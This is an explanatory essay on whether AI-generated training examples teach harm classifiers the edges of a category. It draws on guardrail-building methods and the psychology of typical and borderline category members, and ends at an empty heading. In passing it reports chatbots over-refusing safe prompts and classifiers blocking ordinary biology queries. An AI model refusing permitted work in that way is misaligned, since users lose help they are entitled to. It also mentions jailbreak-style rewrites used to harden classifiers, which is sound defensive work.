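# Do AI-generated examples capture the edges of harm categories, or only their typical cases?

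## What is the edge of a harm category, and what is being asked?

A harm classifier is a model that labels a text as falling inside or outside a category of harmful content, such as threats, hate speech or instructions for making weapons. Social networks use harm classifiers to find posts to remove. AI companies use them, often under the name guardrails, to block dangerous requests to their chatbots and dangerous replies from them. A written policy defines what each category includes and excludes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the rules for its classifiers a constitution.

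Classifiers are usually trained without the text of the policy they enforce. In the traditional method, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, people label thousands of texts according to the policy, and the classifier learns from the labels alone what separates the harmful texts from the rest. The points at which it switches from one label to the other form its decision boundary. Nobody writes that boundary down, and it depends on which examples the developers happened to supply.

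Language models increasingly write those examples, so it matters whether the examples teach a classifier where a harm category ends or only what its typical members look like. A badly placed boundary causes practical problems. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's classifiers blocked almost all biology queries when its Claude Fable 5 model launched.

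A developer can do without examples by giving a larger model the policy at the moment of use and letting it reason about each text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. But they are slow and expensive to run on every text, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform them. *BARRED* (2026), which presents a method for training guardrails purely on generated text, also describes policy-reading guardrails as larger, slower and less accurate than a model trained for the one task. Labelled examples are therefore still useful, and the developer needs a source of them.

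### Why developers generate their examples

Real harmful text is hard to find. Threats of violence will be the running example from here on. Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, hand-coded 30,000 posts from Reddit, the right-wing network Parler and a forum for "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The forum has a reputation for violent fantasy, and Parler did little moderation, but the coders judged only 243 of the 30,000 posts (0.81%) violent. On Reddit, which does moderate, they judged 12 of 9,973 posts violent. Three people coded every post, so finding those 12 took about 30,000 readings.

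Privacy is another reason to use generated examples. Google wanted a classifier to check the output of a language model that runs on phones, but the real unsafe content it could have used for training was highly sensitive. In *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*, Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024) describe how their team tuned a language model on the sensitive texts under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result would be nearly the same with or without any one person's data. The team then trained the classifier on texts that the tuned model wrote. Public data is often a poor substitute for real user data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that contractors who talk to an AI assistant for a research dataset will likely be more alike, more articulate and more self-censored than real users.

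Collecting harmful posts is also unpleasant. Chen and colleagues gave their coders guidelines for taking breaks and let them skip the worst posts. They cite research that found symptoms of post-traumatic stress among commercial moderators.

Sometimes there are no past violations to collect because the policy is new. When IBM researchers wanted to detect text that stigmatises people for some characteristic (their example is a parent who won't hire a babysitter with facial scars), they found little or no labelled data. They took a list of stigmas from the psychology literature, prompted language models to write examples, and labelled the results by hand (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*). Companies with specialised products have a similar problem. A bank's guardrail may have to catch requests that would look harmless anywhere else, and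 public datasets don't cover them, as Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) note in *GRAID*, based on their work at Capital One.

These are good reasons. A developer who generates examples isn't necessarily cutting corners, since the alternative may be a dozen Reddit posts or none.

### From a policy to a working classifier

Developers use a policy to write a prompt, generate texts with it, label the texts, train a model on them and set a threshold. The details of every step vary, but the basic outline is fairly stable.

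A harm category begins with written rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote one list of restricted content and one of permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a plainer example, in which recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

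The developer then turns the rules into prompts for a language model. The Qwen team split its policy into finer topics, gathered a few seed prompts for each, and asked models to write similar ones. For variety, the team also told the models to include particular keywords, such as "TNT" or "black powder" for explosives, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

Generating harmful examples is awkward because most commercial models have been trained to avoid writing harmful text. The Qwen team got its unsafe replies from base models, which haven't yet had that training. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had tuned to be useful but not to be harmless. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) also warns that if a developer simply asks for "unsafe" examples, the output reflects the generating model's own alignment rather than the developer's intended policy.

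Developers usually add variation afterwards. Sharma and colleagues translated their texts into other languages, paraphrased them, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Many developers also generate harmless look-alikes. The Qwen team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the classifier wouldn't treat the word "make" as a warning sign. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes the same idea on a larger scale, with 74 language models writing pairs of risky and harmless texts that share surface wording.

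Next, every text needs a label. Sometimes the prompt determines it, so a text counts as a threat because the developer asked for one. Otherwise people or other models assign the label. The Qwen team had several models vote on labels, and the results reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a set that humans had labelled. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful texts that get flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The finished training set had more than 1.19 million items, part human-annotated and part generated.

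Training adjusts the classifier so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier then gives each new text a score, and the system acts when the score is above a threshold the developer picks. In Sharma and colleagues' system, one classifier rescores the chatbot's reply after each new word or word fragment, and the system cuts the reply off once the score passes the threshold.

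### Two ways to be wrong

A classifier makes a false positive when it flags harmless content and a false negative when it misses harmful content. A developer can always trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, since a lower threshold gives more false positives and a higher one gives more false negatives. But moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. If the classifier scores "This workout is killing me" above a veiled but genuine threat, no threshold gets both right. To fix that, the developer has to change the training so that the classifier learns a differently shaped boundary.

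When harmful posts are rare, even a low error rate can produce many mistaken flags. Chen and colleagues coded 30,000 posts, of which 243 were violent. A classifier that caught 90% of the violent posts and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would catch about 219 violent posts and flag about 298 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes.

Real systems make both errors. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten of its removals was an error. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a similar figure for the first half of 2026, with about 91% of removals on Facebook correct. Those figures cover Meta's enforcement in general, so we can't attribute all of the errors to classifiers. IBM provides a clearer example of classifier error. When Achintalwar and colleagues put their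 detector for implicit hate into an internal tool there, users found that it kept flagging innocuous text. One of the team's responses was to generate more training examples.

### Three different things that "edge" can mean

"I will kill you" is about as typical as a threat gets. People who worry about the edges of the category may mean atypical members, borderline cases or near misses. These are easy to confuse because all three are hard for classifiers, but they are hard for different reasons.

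| Text | Is it a threat? | Does it resemble most threats? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will kill you" | Yes | Yes | Typical member |
| "Lovely wooden house. They burn so easily," sent to a witness before a trial | Yes | No | Atypical member |
| "Someone should teach you a lesson" | Informed people disagree | Somewhat | Borderline case |
| "This workout is killing me" | No | In one word | Near miss |
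| "I will kill you," quoted in a police report | No | Word for word | Near miss |

An *atypical member* clearly belongs to the category but is unlike most other members. The remark about the house contains no violent verb and no stated intention, but nobody who knows about the trial would doubt that it belongs. Written policies try to cover such cases. Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy covers "coded statements" when there is both a sign of threat, such as a hint that the writer knows where someone lives, and a contextual sign, such as a report from the target. Classifiers have more trouble with atypical members. The models that Chen and colleagues trained frequently missed euphemisms and coded language, and struggled with political threats made through historical references, such as mentions of guillotines.

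A case is *borderline* if informed people disagree about whether it belongs in the category, or if the policy leaves that unclear. "Someone should teach you a lesson" could mean a beating or a telling-off. The coders in the study by Chen and colleagues disagreed about 676 posts, well over twice the number they finally labelled violent. They split over implied threats, hypotheticals ("if this happens, people should do that") and hyperbole, such as "destroying" an opponent in a debate. Institutions disagree too. Meta removed a track of drill music, a style of rap, under its violence policy, but the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, found in *UK Drill Music* (2022) that the removal didn't fit Meta's own standards. The Qwen team gave its classifier a third label, "controversial", for content of roughly this kind, which the classifier treats as unsafe in strict mode and safe in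 loose mode.

An example can be atypical without being borderline. The house remark is unusual but, given the trial, clearly a threat. "Someone should teach you a lesson" is an ordinary phrase, yet people can disagree about whether it is a threat. A classifier that misses the house remark may need to see more veiled threats, but more examples won't help with the lesson remark until somebody decides how to label it. The judgment also depends on context. Without the trial, the house remark might be borderline, or just a comment about fire safety. The label therefore applies to the text together with its circumstances, and a classifier that sees only the text may have a harder task than the people who labeled it.

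A *near miss* resembles members of the category but clearly lies outside it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether chatbots refuse too much, using 250 plainly safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. Some rely on figures of speech (killing time), some on harmless targets (killing weeds) and some on settings such as video games. The test also includes unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits, so "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) is paired with "kill a person". One version of Meta's Llama 2 model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. The police report is a different sort of near miss, because the wording is identical to a real threat and only its use differs.

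Whether a text belongs to a harm category depends on the policy and, under some policies, on context, so the same text can be a near miss in one case and a member in another. Chen and colleagues don't count a post that merely reports violence, and they note that an earlier dataset of YouTube comments differs from theirs on this. They also don't count a call for the United States to invade Canada and kill everyone if an ordinary user posts it, because that user has no army, but they add that the same words from a president could qualify. Meta treats "I hope they kill the terrorists" as non-credible unless there is specific evidence otherwise.

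### Three claims inside one question

The worry about generated examples is really three claims, and people who hold one of them often slide into the other two.

1. **Generated examples bunch around typical cases.** Ask a language model for a thousand threats, and most will be variations on "I will kill you", with very few burning houses among them. This is a claim about a pile of texts, and anyone could check it without training a classifier at all.
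2. **Bunching misplaces the boundary.** A classifier that learns from those thousand threats will let the house remark through, or flag the workout, or both. This is a claim about learning. If it's true, it applies just as well to a bunched set that humans wrote.
3. **Asking for edge cases repairs the fault.** Tell the model to write veiled threats, disputed remarks and innocent look-alikes, add them to the training set, and the boundary moves to where the policy puts it. This is a claim about what models can write on request and about whether the labels on the results are right.

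Each of these claims can be true without the others. Bunching might be real but harmless, for instance because the classifier is itself a language model whose earlier training included plenty of veiled threats. Bunching might do serious harm wherever it occurs, but a careful developer's generated set might not bunch. A model might write excellent veiled threats whenever someone asks, but the classifier might not need them. Or the first two claims might hold and the third fail, because the model just writes more jokes about workouts when asked for borderline threats.

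## What does psychology say about typical and borderline members of a category?

Psychologists have been asking people for examples of categories for decades. Their experiments mostly concern everyday categories such as fruit, furniture and weapons, but they bear directly on the worry about generated threats. Psychologists have studied which members people think of when asked for examples, and how well people can say where a category ends.

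### Categories as definitions

The older account, the classical view, defines a category by a list of features that every member must have and that together are enough for membership. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson explain that, on this view, a candidate either has the defining features and belongs to the category, or lacks them and doesn't. All bachelors are therefore equally bachelors. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, describe this view as the assumption behind much work on categories in philosophy, psychology, linguistics and anthropology.

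Not everyone shared this view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Categorization* retells a Buddhist dialogue in which the monk Nagasena asks King Milinda what makes his chariot a chariot. No single part, such as the wheels, yoke or chassis, is enough. The parts must be assembled and working together, and Nagasena argues that a name is only a conventional label for such an arrangement.

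### Some members are better examples than others

In the early 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch began asking people how good an example of its category each item was. Rosch and Mervis invited their students to think of a "doggy dog" and suggested that a retriever is a doggier dog than a Pekinese. The students then rated pictures from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor fit). People answer such questions easily and reliably, though the questions would be odd if the classical view were right and all members belonged equally. Their ratings also predict how they do on other tasks. For example, people are quicker to confirm that an item belongs to its category when it is typical.

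The scale's instructions told students to use 7 both for a very poor example and for something that wasn't a member at all. This is a flaw for harm categories, because a developer who has to label the remark about the wooden house needs to know whether it is an unusual member or falls outside the category.

Rosch and Mervis wanted to know why some members of a category seem more typical than others. They took an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word covers may overlap as relatives do, with one pair sharing a nose and another pair sharing a chin, without any single feature common to them all. Suppose four items have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with the one next to it, but no feature appears in all four.

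To test this, they chose six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with 20 items in each. The most typical weapons were gun, knife and sword, and the least typical were words, foot and screwdriver. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes. Each attribute's score was the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores, so items with many widely shared attributes scored highly.

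This score tracked typicality closely. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean that both ranked the items in the same order. Hardly any attributes were true of all 20 items in a category, and those that were tended to be useless as definitions ("you eat it" is true of all fruit, but also of bread).

The five most typical weapons had nine attributes in common, and the five least typical had none. Rosch and Mervis use this result to explain why people who heard about their work kept insisting that members of a category must have many features in common, even when they couldn't name one that held up against counterexamples. These people were probably thinking of the best examples of the category, which do have a lot in common. Anyone who drafts a harm policy with "I will kill you" in mind could make the same mistake.

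Everyday categories come with a lifetime of experience attached, so Rosch and Mervis also made up some new ones out of letters. One had this structure:

- JXPHM
- XPHMQ
- PHMQB
- HMQBL
- MQBLF
- QBLFS

No letter appears in all six strings. M and Q appear in five of them, while J and S appear in one each. Each string's score is the sum of these counts for its letters. The two middle strings score 21, and the two end strings score 15. Students learned to tell categories like this one from a second set of strings that shared no letters with it. They made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the end strings, and they were still slower on the end strings after practice (692 milliseconds against 560).

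In a further experiment, all the strings in a category resembled one another equally, but some shared letters with the rival category. Students made 7.1 errors on the strings with the least overlap and 12.6 on those with the most, and they also judged the overlapping strings less typical. Real categories show a similar pattern. Less typical weapons tend to fit better in another category, as a screwdriver does among tools. A member can therefore be hard to classify either because it has little in common with its own category, like the house remark, or because it has a lot in common with a neighbouring one, like a real threat phrased as a joke.

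### Which members people name

When people list the members of a category, they mostly list typical ones. For example, a person asked to name weapons is much more likely to say "gun" than "screwdriver". Mervis, Catlin and Rosch (1976) compared typicality ratings with norms for how often people produce each item when given the category's name, and found that people produced the more typical items more often. This listing task is the closest human counterpart to prompting a model for threats.

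The same project found that how common an item is doesn't correlate with how typical it is. Rosch and Mervis cite this as evidence that typicality depends on how attributes are spread through a category, not on frequency. The examples people name may therefore be a poor guide to what is common in the world, and the threats they think of first may not be the ones moderators see most.

Bellezza (1984) had people generate category members twice, a week apart. On a measure where identical lists would score 1, consistency was 0.69 between one person's two lists and 0.44 between different people's lists. So a developer who asks a hundred people to list threats should get more variety than one who asks the same person a hundred times, even if all of the lists lean towards typical threats.

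People also know far more members of a category than they name. Someone who lists guns, knives and swords as weapons would probably agree that an attacker can use a screwdriver as one. A list of mostly typical members shows what comes to mind when someone is asked, but it's weak evidence of what they could recognise, or could name if asked differently. Likewise, a model that writes a thousand versions of "I will kill you" may still be able to recognise less typical threats, or write them if prompted differently.

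### When the best example is an extreme one

Family resemblance makes the typical member of a category a kind of average. That works well for fruit but badly for categories that people put together for a purpose, such as foods to eat on a diet. The best example of a diet food is the one with the fewest calories, not the average number for the category, because the purpose is to lose weight. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou called a property like "zero calories" an ideal.

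Barsalou (1985) compared three possible sources of typicality: closeness to the category's average, closeness to its ideal, and how often people think they have encountered the item as a member of that category. The last measure is narrower than how common the item is overall. Chickens are common, for example, but people don't often think of them as birds. All three measures predicted typicality in ordinary categories such as fruit, but only closeness to the ideal and frequency predicted it in goal-based categories.

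Barsalou also concluded that these typicality gradients depend on the situation. A small, light present may be an excellent example of a birthday present for someone about to board a plane and a mediocre one for someone at home. The wording and setting of a request for examples presumably also affect which members seem like good ones.

### Where people stop agreeing

None of these ratings shows whether a category has a sharp boundary. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students 540 yes-or-no questions about membership, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and repeated all the questions about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was.

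In McCloskey and Glucksberg's study, students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often contradicted their own earlier answers. The researchers conclude that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear line between members and non-members. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, calls such concepts vague and compares them to "tall", since there is arguably no precise height at which a person becomes tall.

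People's contradictions of their own earlier answers are stronger evidence of blurry category boundaries than their disagreements with one another. People who disagree might each have a sharp boundary in a different place, but that can't explain why the same person would say yes to bookends one month and no the next. Still, people were considerably more consistent with themselves than with each other, so some of the disagreement probably comes from settled differences between people.

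People in these data also sometimes rated an item as typical of a category but did not count it as a member. One item had an average typicality of 8.04 out of 10, yet slightly more than half of the answers put it outside the category. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed the figures and found that the chance of a "yes" mostly follows typicality along a single curve, with systematic exceptions. Some of the exceptions were unfamiliar items, and others were items that people associate with a category for reasons unrelated to membership. Both kinds could also occur among threats. A plain threat may seem odd to a moderator because its slang is unfamiliar, while a news report about a shooting is strongly associated with violence but threatens nobody.

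### The odd-number objection

Some members of a category can be better examples than others without membership itself coming in degrees. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) showed this in *What some concepts might not be*. They repeated Rosch's rating experiment with four categories that earlier researchers had used (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that seem to have exact definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). People gave graded ratings in both groups of categories. They will say, for example, that 400 is a better even number than 798.

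People were also faster to verify typical members of the well-defined categories, as they were with fruit. In a third experiment, Armstrong and colleagues first asked a new group whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. The group judged categories such as odd number to be well defined, but still rated some members as better examples than others.

So a typicality gradient can't prove that a category's boundary is fuzzy, since odd numbers have a gradient and a perfectly sharp boundary. This objection weakens McCloskey and Glucksberg's evidence much less, because their students gave yes-or-no answers and kept changing them. But a developer can't infer how blurry the category of threats is from the fact that some threats are more typical than others.

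Armstrong and colleagues outline a possible explanation, on which people have a concept and, separately, a procedure for spotting its members. A grandmother is the mother of a parent, but we often spot grandmothers by things like grey hair. Ratings of typicality would then reflect the spotting procedure and leave the concept itself untouched. (They aren't fully satisfied with this, and go on to argue that lists of features are too crude to describe mental categories in general.)

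The distinction fits harm classifiers rather well. The policy defines a threat, and the classifier learns a way of spotting threats from the examples it gets. A crude way of spotting them would flag a near miss such as "This workout is killing me", which isn't a threat under the policy, much as someone might mistake a childless woman with grey hair for a grandmother.

Typicality can affect people's yes-or-no judgments even when they know a category's exact definition. Educated adults are more likely to accept an equilateral triangle as a triangle than a scalene one, whose sides all have different lengths, though rejecting either is a mistake. A moderator with a clear policy might similarly fail to recognize a veiled threat as a threat.

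### Is an accidental truth a lie?

The word "lie" is a closer comparison to harmful text than fruit or odd numbers, because calling something a lie is partly a moral judgment and depends on what the speaker had in mind. The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay (1981) proposed that the prototype of a lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a post on hellog, a Japanese blog about the history of English, quotes their summary of the results.

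Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories, one for each combination of three elements that could be present or absent, and asked people how far the character in each story had lied. The story with all three elements got by far the highest score, and the story with none got by far the lowest. In 19 pairs of stories, one story had every element of the other plus at least one more. Most people gave the fuller story the higher score in all 19 pairs, and 18 of these results were significant at the 0.01 level.

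They then compared stories that differed in exactly two elements to see which mattered more. The speaker's belief mattered most, then the intention to deceive, then actual falsity. The invented cases below are in the order this ranking predicts, from most to least of a lie.

| Case | Does the speaker believe it is false? | Does the speaker mean to deceive? | Is it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy who ate the cake says that he didn't | Yes | Yes | Yes |
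| A student tells a friend that the library is shut, thinking it's open, but it has closed early | Yes | Yes | No |
| A guest calls a dull party lovely, and the host takes it as a formality | Yes | No | Yes |
| A man sends a tourist the wrong way because his map is out of date | No | No | Yes |

Coleman and Kay's graded scores seem to be good evidence that lying comes in degrees, and later studies of Arabic and Spanish speakers got similar results. But people give graded scores even to odd numbers, so "lie" may still have a sharp definition, with the third element only making a lie more typical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* reports that the most widely accepted definition requires a statement that the speaker doesn't believe and an intention that someone else should believe it. That definition keeps the two elements that Coleman and Kay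 found most important and drops the one they found least important.

Yes-or-no questions give some support to the sharp definition. Turri and Turri (2015) found that nearly 80% of people called a dishonest but true statement a lie, while only 10% said the same of an honest but false one. But about a fifth did not call the dishonest but true statement a lie, and in at least one other study the truth of the statement mattered most. People seem to agree about clear lies and about whether each element makes a statement more or less like a lie, but to disagree about how much of each is needed for a statement to count as one.

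Coleman and Kay's method is useful whether or not one accepts their theory. If they had asked people for examples of lies, they would probably have got stories like the one about the cake. Because they worked through every combination of elements, they also got accidental truths and polite formalities.

### What kind of category is a threat?

On paper, a harm category is more like "odd number" than "furniture" because it has a written definition. Legal systems use definitions to reduce uncertainty about who is guilty of what, and content policies use them to reduce uncertainty about which posts break the rules. Meta's rule on coded statements, for instance, requires both a sign of threat and a sign from the context. A policy can also settle a disputed case by stating the answer. A rule that bookends count as furniture would presumably have ended the Princeton students' disagreement about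 them.

But the comparison with odd numbers is limited. Anyone who divides a number by two will get the same answer about whether it is odd. To check whether a remark contains a sign of threat, somebody has to decide what counts as a sign and what counts as a threat, and both words have borderline cases, as "furniture" does. The policy moves some of the vagueness from the category into the terms of the rule. Chen and colleagues gave their coders written guidelines, and the coders still disagreed about 676 posts. A good policy can reduce the number of borderline cases, but it probably can't eliminate them.

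The people who write examples may also be thinking of the everyday meaning of a category rather than the policy's definition. An ordinary user's call to invade Canada and kill everyone sounds violent, and someone making up violent posts might well include it, but the rules that Chen and colleagues used don't cover it.

Harm categories may have ideals too, because they exist for a purpose, as foods for a diet do. Platforms ban threats to prevent fear and injury, so the best example of a threat might be a very severe one that names the victim, the weapon and the hour. This is a guess, since Barsalou's experiments weren't about threats. Researchers could easily test it by asking people to rate a few hundred threats for typicality and severity, then checking whether the most typical ones are middling or extreme in severity.

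The answer would matter to a developer because different examples would be missing in each case. If a writer asked for examples tends towards the average, the developer gets stock phrases and misses unusual wordings. If the writer tends towards the ideal, the developer gets lurid threats and misses mild ones such as "You'd better watch yourself". The house remark could easily be missing from both sets.

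Even a sharp rule would be hard to learn from typical members alone. Suppose someone has to work out what "odd number" means from examples, with 3, 5 and 7 labelled as members and 4, 6 and 8 as non-members. Both "odd" and "prime" fit these labels, and the learner can't tell which is right without an example like 9, which is odd but not prime.

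## When do typical training examples put the boundary in the wrong place?

Someone who has learned about odd numbers from 3, 5 and 7 may or may not recognize 9 as odd, depending on how they get from the examples to a rule. Psychologists have two well-developed models of that step, both simple enough to work through by hand. These models describe people, but many classifiers work on similar principles, so the models help explain when training on very similar examples of threats would cause problems.

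### Averages and memories

Both models treat each item as a point in a space where similar items lie close together. Under the *prototype rule*, the learner averages the examples of each category and assigns a new item to the category with the nearest average. On a single scale, the boundary is halfway between the two averages. Once the learner has computed the averages, it no longer needs the examples.

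The *generalized context model*, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986, has no averages. The learner remembers every exemplar and compares a new item with all of them. The similarity of two items is exp(−c × distance), which is 1 for identical items and shrinks towards 0 as they get further apart. The probability that the learner puts a new item in category A is:

(sum of exp(−c × distance) over the exemplars of A) ÷ (sum of exp(−c × distance) over all exemplars)

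In *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, Stewart and Chater (2002) explain that distant exemplars still affect categorization when the constant c is small. When c is large, only near neighbours do, and the switch from one category to the other is steeper.

Suppose a learner judges texts only by how violent their wording is, from 0 to 10. It has seen three ordinary threats, scored 7, 8 and 9, and three harmless texts, scored 2, 3 and 4. The remark about the wooden house has no violent words, so it scores 1. The threats average 8 and the harmless texts average 3, so the prototype rule puts the boundary at 5.5 and wrongly classifies the remark as harmless. With c = 1, the generalized context model gives the remark only a 0.7% chance of being a threat.

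Adding the house remark to the training set with the right label lowers the average threat from 8 to 6.25 and moves the prototype rule's boundary to about 4.6. The rule still misses the house remark, and it now flags texts at 5 that it used to let through. The prototype rule fails on such exceptions because a single average can't represent a member that lies on the far side of the other category.

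The generalized context model performs better. The remark's chance of being a threat rises to 64% because it is identical to a stored exemplar, and the effect stays local. A text at 5 goes from 27% to 29%, and a text at 1.5 is still classified as harmless, at 40%. But a harmless comment at exactly 1 would also get 64%. The learner needs a second feature, such as whether the text mentions somebody's home, to distinguish that comment from the house remark.

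*Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) reviews a decades-long dispute among psychologists over whether exemplar or prototype models better describe how people categorize. In a 1978 experiment, Medin and Schaffer taught people to sort nine items, each with four two-valued features, into two categories. Three of the items shared only half their features with their own category's prototype. Exemplar models fitted people's answers better than prototype models did, and more than 30 experiments have used the same design.

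Critics replied that categories this small and confusing are nothing like natural ones. In one study, only 36 of 96 participants got through all nine items without an error even once in 32 attempts. The design is also a weak test. Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues (2016), in *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs*, compared 933 possible experiments of this type and calculated that the best would be about 2.5 times as informative per participant as this one.

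People may well use both prototypes and exemplars. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, tracked learners through successive stages of training. According to Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, the prototype model fitted the learners' early choices better and the exemplar model fitted their later ones. For a developer, the house remark is a problem under either model if it is missing from the training set. Under the prototype model, adding it doesn't solve the problem.

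### Three bunched training sets

In the first example, the training set lacked one unusual threat. A second example shows what happens when the whole set is too narrow or too extreme. Suppose there are equal numbers of real harmless and harmful texts, and each text has a severity score. Harmless texts average 0 and harmful texts average 2. Both groups follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of each group lie within 1 of its average. The best boundary is at 1, where the two curves cross. The classifier misses the 15.9% of harmful texts that score below 1 and wrongly flags the 15.9% of harmless texts that score above it. No classifier using only this score can make fewer errors overall.

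A developer now trains on generated texts instead, and has enough of them for the classifier to learn their averages and spreads exactly.

In the first set, both groups have the right averages but half the real spread. The boundary stays at 1, so the classifier makes the same errors on real texts as before. But if the developer tests it on more generated texts, the error rate appears to be only 2.3%, because almost none of them lie near the boundary. The classifier is also overconfident. It assigns a real text that scores 1.5 a 98% chance of being harmful, but the true chance is 73%.

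That overconfidence causes mistakes if the developer relies on the probabilities. Suppose the system should remove a text only if it is at least 90% likely to be harmful. With correct probabilities, a text would reach 90% at a score of 2.10, and the system would remove 1.8% of harmless texts. The overconfident classifier reaches 90% at a score of 1.27, so the system removes 10.1% of harmless texts.

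In the second set, the spreads are still half the real ones, but the generated threats average 3 instead of 2. This could happen if the generating model writes threats that are closer to an ideal example than to an average one. The boundary moves to 1.5, and the classifier misses 30.9% of real threats, nearly twice as many as before, even though its error rate on generated test texts falls to 0.1%.

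In the third set, the harmless texts are realistic, but the threats have the right average and only half the real spread. The classifier learns a separate spread for each group, which makes its rule quadratic. It labels a text harmful only if it scores between about 1.17 and 4.16, so the most extreme threats pass as harmless. For example, a score of 5 is six standard deviations above the average generated threat but only five above the average harmless text, so the classifier labels it harmless.

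| Training set | Scores the classifier labels harmful | Real harm missed | Real harmless texts flagged | Average error on a test set like the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts | Above 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Both groups too narrow | Above 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Both too narrow, threats too severe | Above 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Only threats too narrow | 1.17 to 4.16 | 21.9% | 12.1% | 8.5% |

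The first two faults are easy to repair because the classifier still ranks texts in the right order. A developer with some real labelled texts can correct the threshold. The third fault is worse because the ranking is wrong. A threat at 5 gets the same harm score as a bland text at 0.33, so no threshold can separate them. A classifier that could only draw a single cut would avoid this fault, so the more flexible classifier does worse here with the same data.

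Real classifiers use thousands of features instead of one severity score, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But the example shows that a classifier can do very well on generated test texts even when its boundary is in the wrong place.

It also shows the risk of adding near misses on only one side of the boundary. Replacing half of the harmless texts in the first set with near misses that average 1 raises the harmless average to 0.5 and moves the prototype rule's boundary from 1 to 1.25. The classifier then misses 22.7% of real harm instead of 15.9%. A developer who adds innocent jokes about workouts probably needs to add mild threats as well.

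### Quarters and pizzas

The third training set raises the question of how to classify an item that falls between a narrow category and a varied one. The psychologist Lance Rips (1989) tested this by asking people to imagine an object halfway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they had seen. They judged it more likely to be a pizza, as Hampton recounts in *Similarity and Categorization*. Pizzas vary in size much more than quarters do, so an unusually small pizza is more plausible than a giant quarter.

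People's judgments of similarity differed from their judgments of likelihood. Hampton reports that people found the object about equally similar to a quarter and a pizza, while Stewart and Chater report that they found it more similar to the quarter. But later work by Smith and Sloman found the difference only when people had to explain their decisions aloud. People also know a good deal about coins and pizzas that isn't in the question.

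Stewart and Chater removed that background knowledge by showing 64 students circles with a dot on the edge. The dot's position determined the category. Each category had eight examples, and the positions had a standard deviation of 11 degrees in one category and 28 degrees in the other. The students then classified a dot exactly halfway between the nearest members of the two categories.

The generalized context model predicts that people will tend to put the halfway dot in the narrow category, because the dot is closer on average to that category's members. A learner who fits a bell curve to each category, like the classifier in the third training set, would favour the varied one. When students saw the examples one at a time, they chose the varied category only 25% of the time, or 37% with a hint that one category varied more. When they saw all the examples together, they chose it 51% of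 the time without the hint and 74% with it.

Other experiments are just as mixed. In two experiments by Cohen, Nosofsky and Zaki (2001), people chose the varied category in 63% of cases when the items had two features but in only 30% to 47% when they had one. *Modeling the Category Variability Effect in an Exemplar-Similarity Framework* (Seitz, Jarecki and Rieskamp, 2023) reports these figures and a new test in which 43 participants chose the narrow category 71% of the time. Two other research groups found that about three quarters of their participants favoured the varied one. Seitz and colleagues also show that an exemplar model can favour the varied category if it measures distance relative to each category's spread.

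If generated threats bunch together and harmless texts vary, the threats are like the quarters. One classifier will flag a text that falls between the two groups and another will let it through, depending on how each generalises. The developer therefore has to measure whether a classifier flags too much or too little, because we can't tell from the bunching alone.

In their last experiment, Stewart and Chater moved the members of the varied category that were furthest from the boundary even further out. The average classification of the items in between didn't change, but 19 of the 32 participants individually changed how they classified them, and 15 of those 19 became less likely to choose the varied category. Neither model predicts this result. At least for people, examples far from the boundary can affect where it goes.

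### How more examples can make things worse

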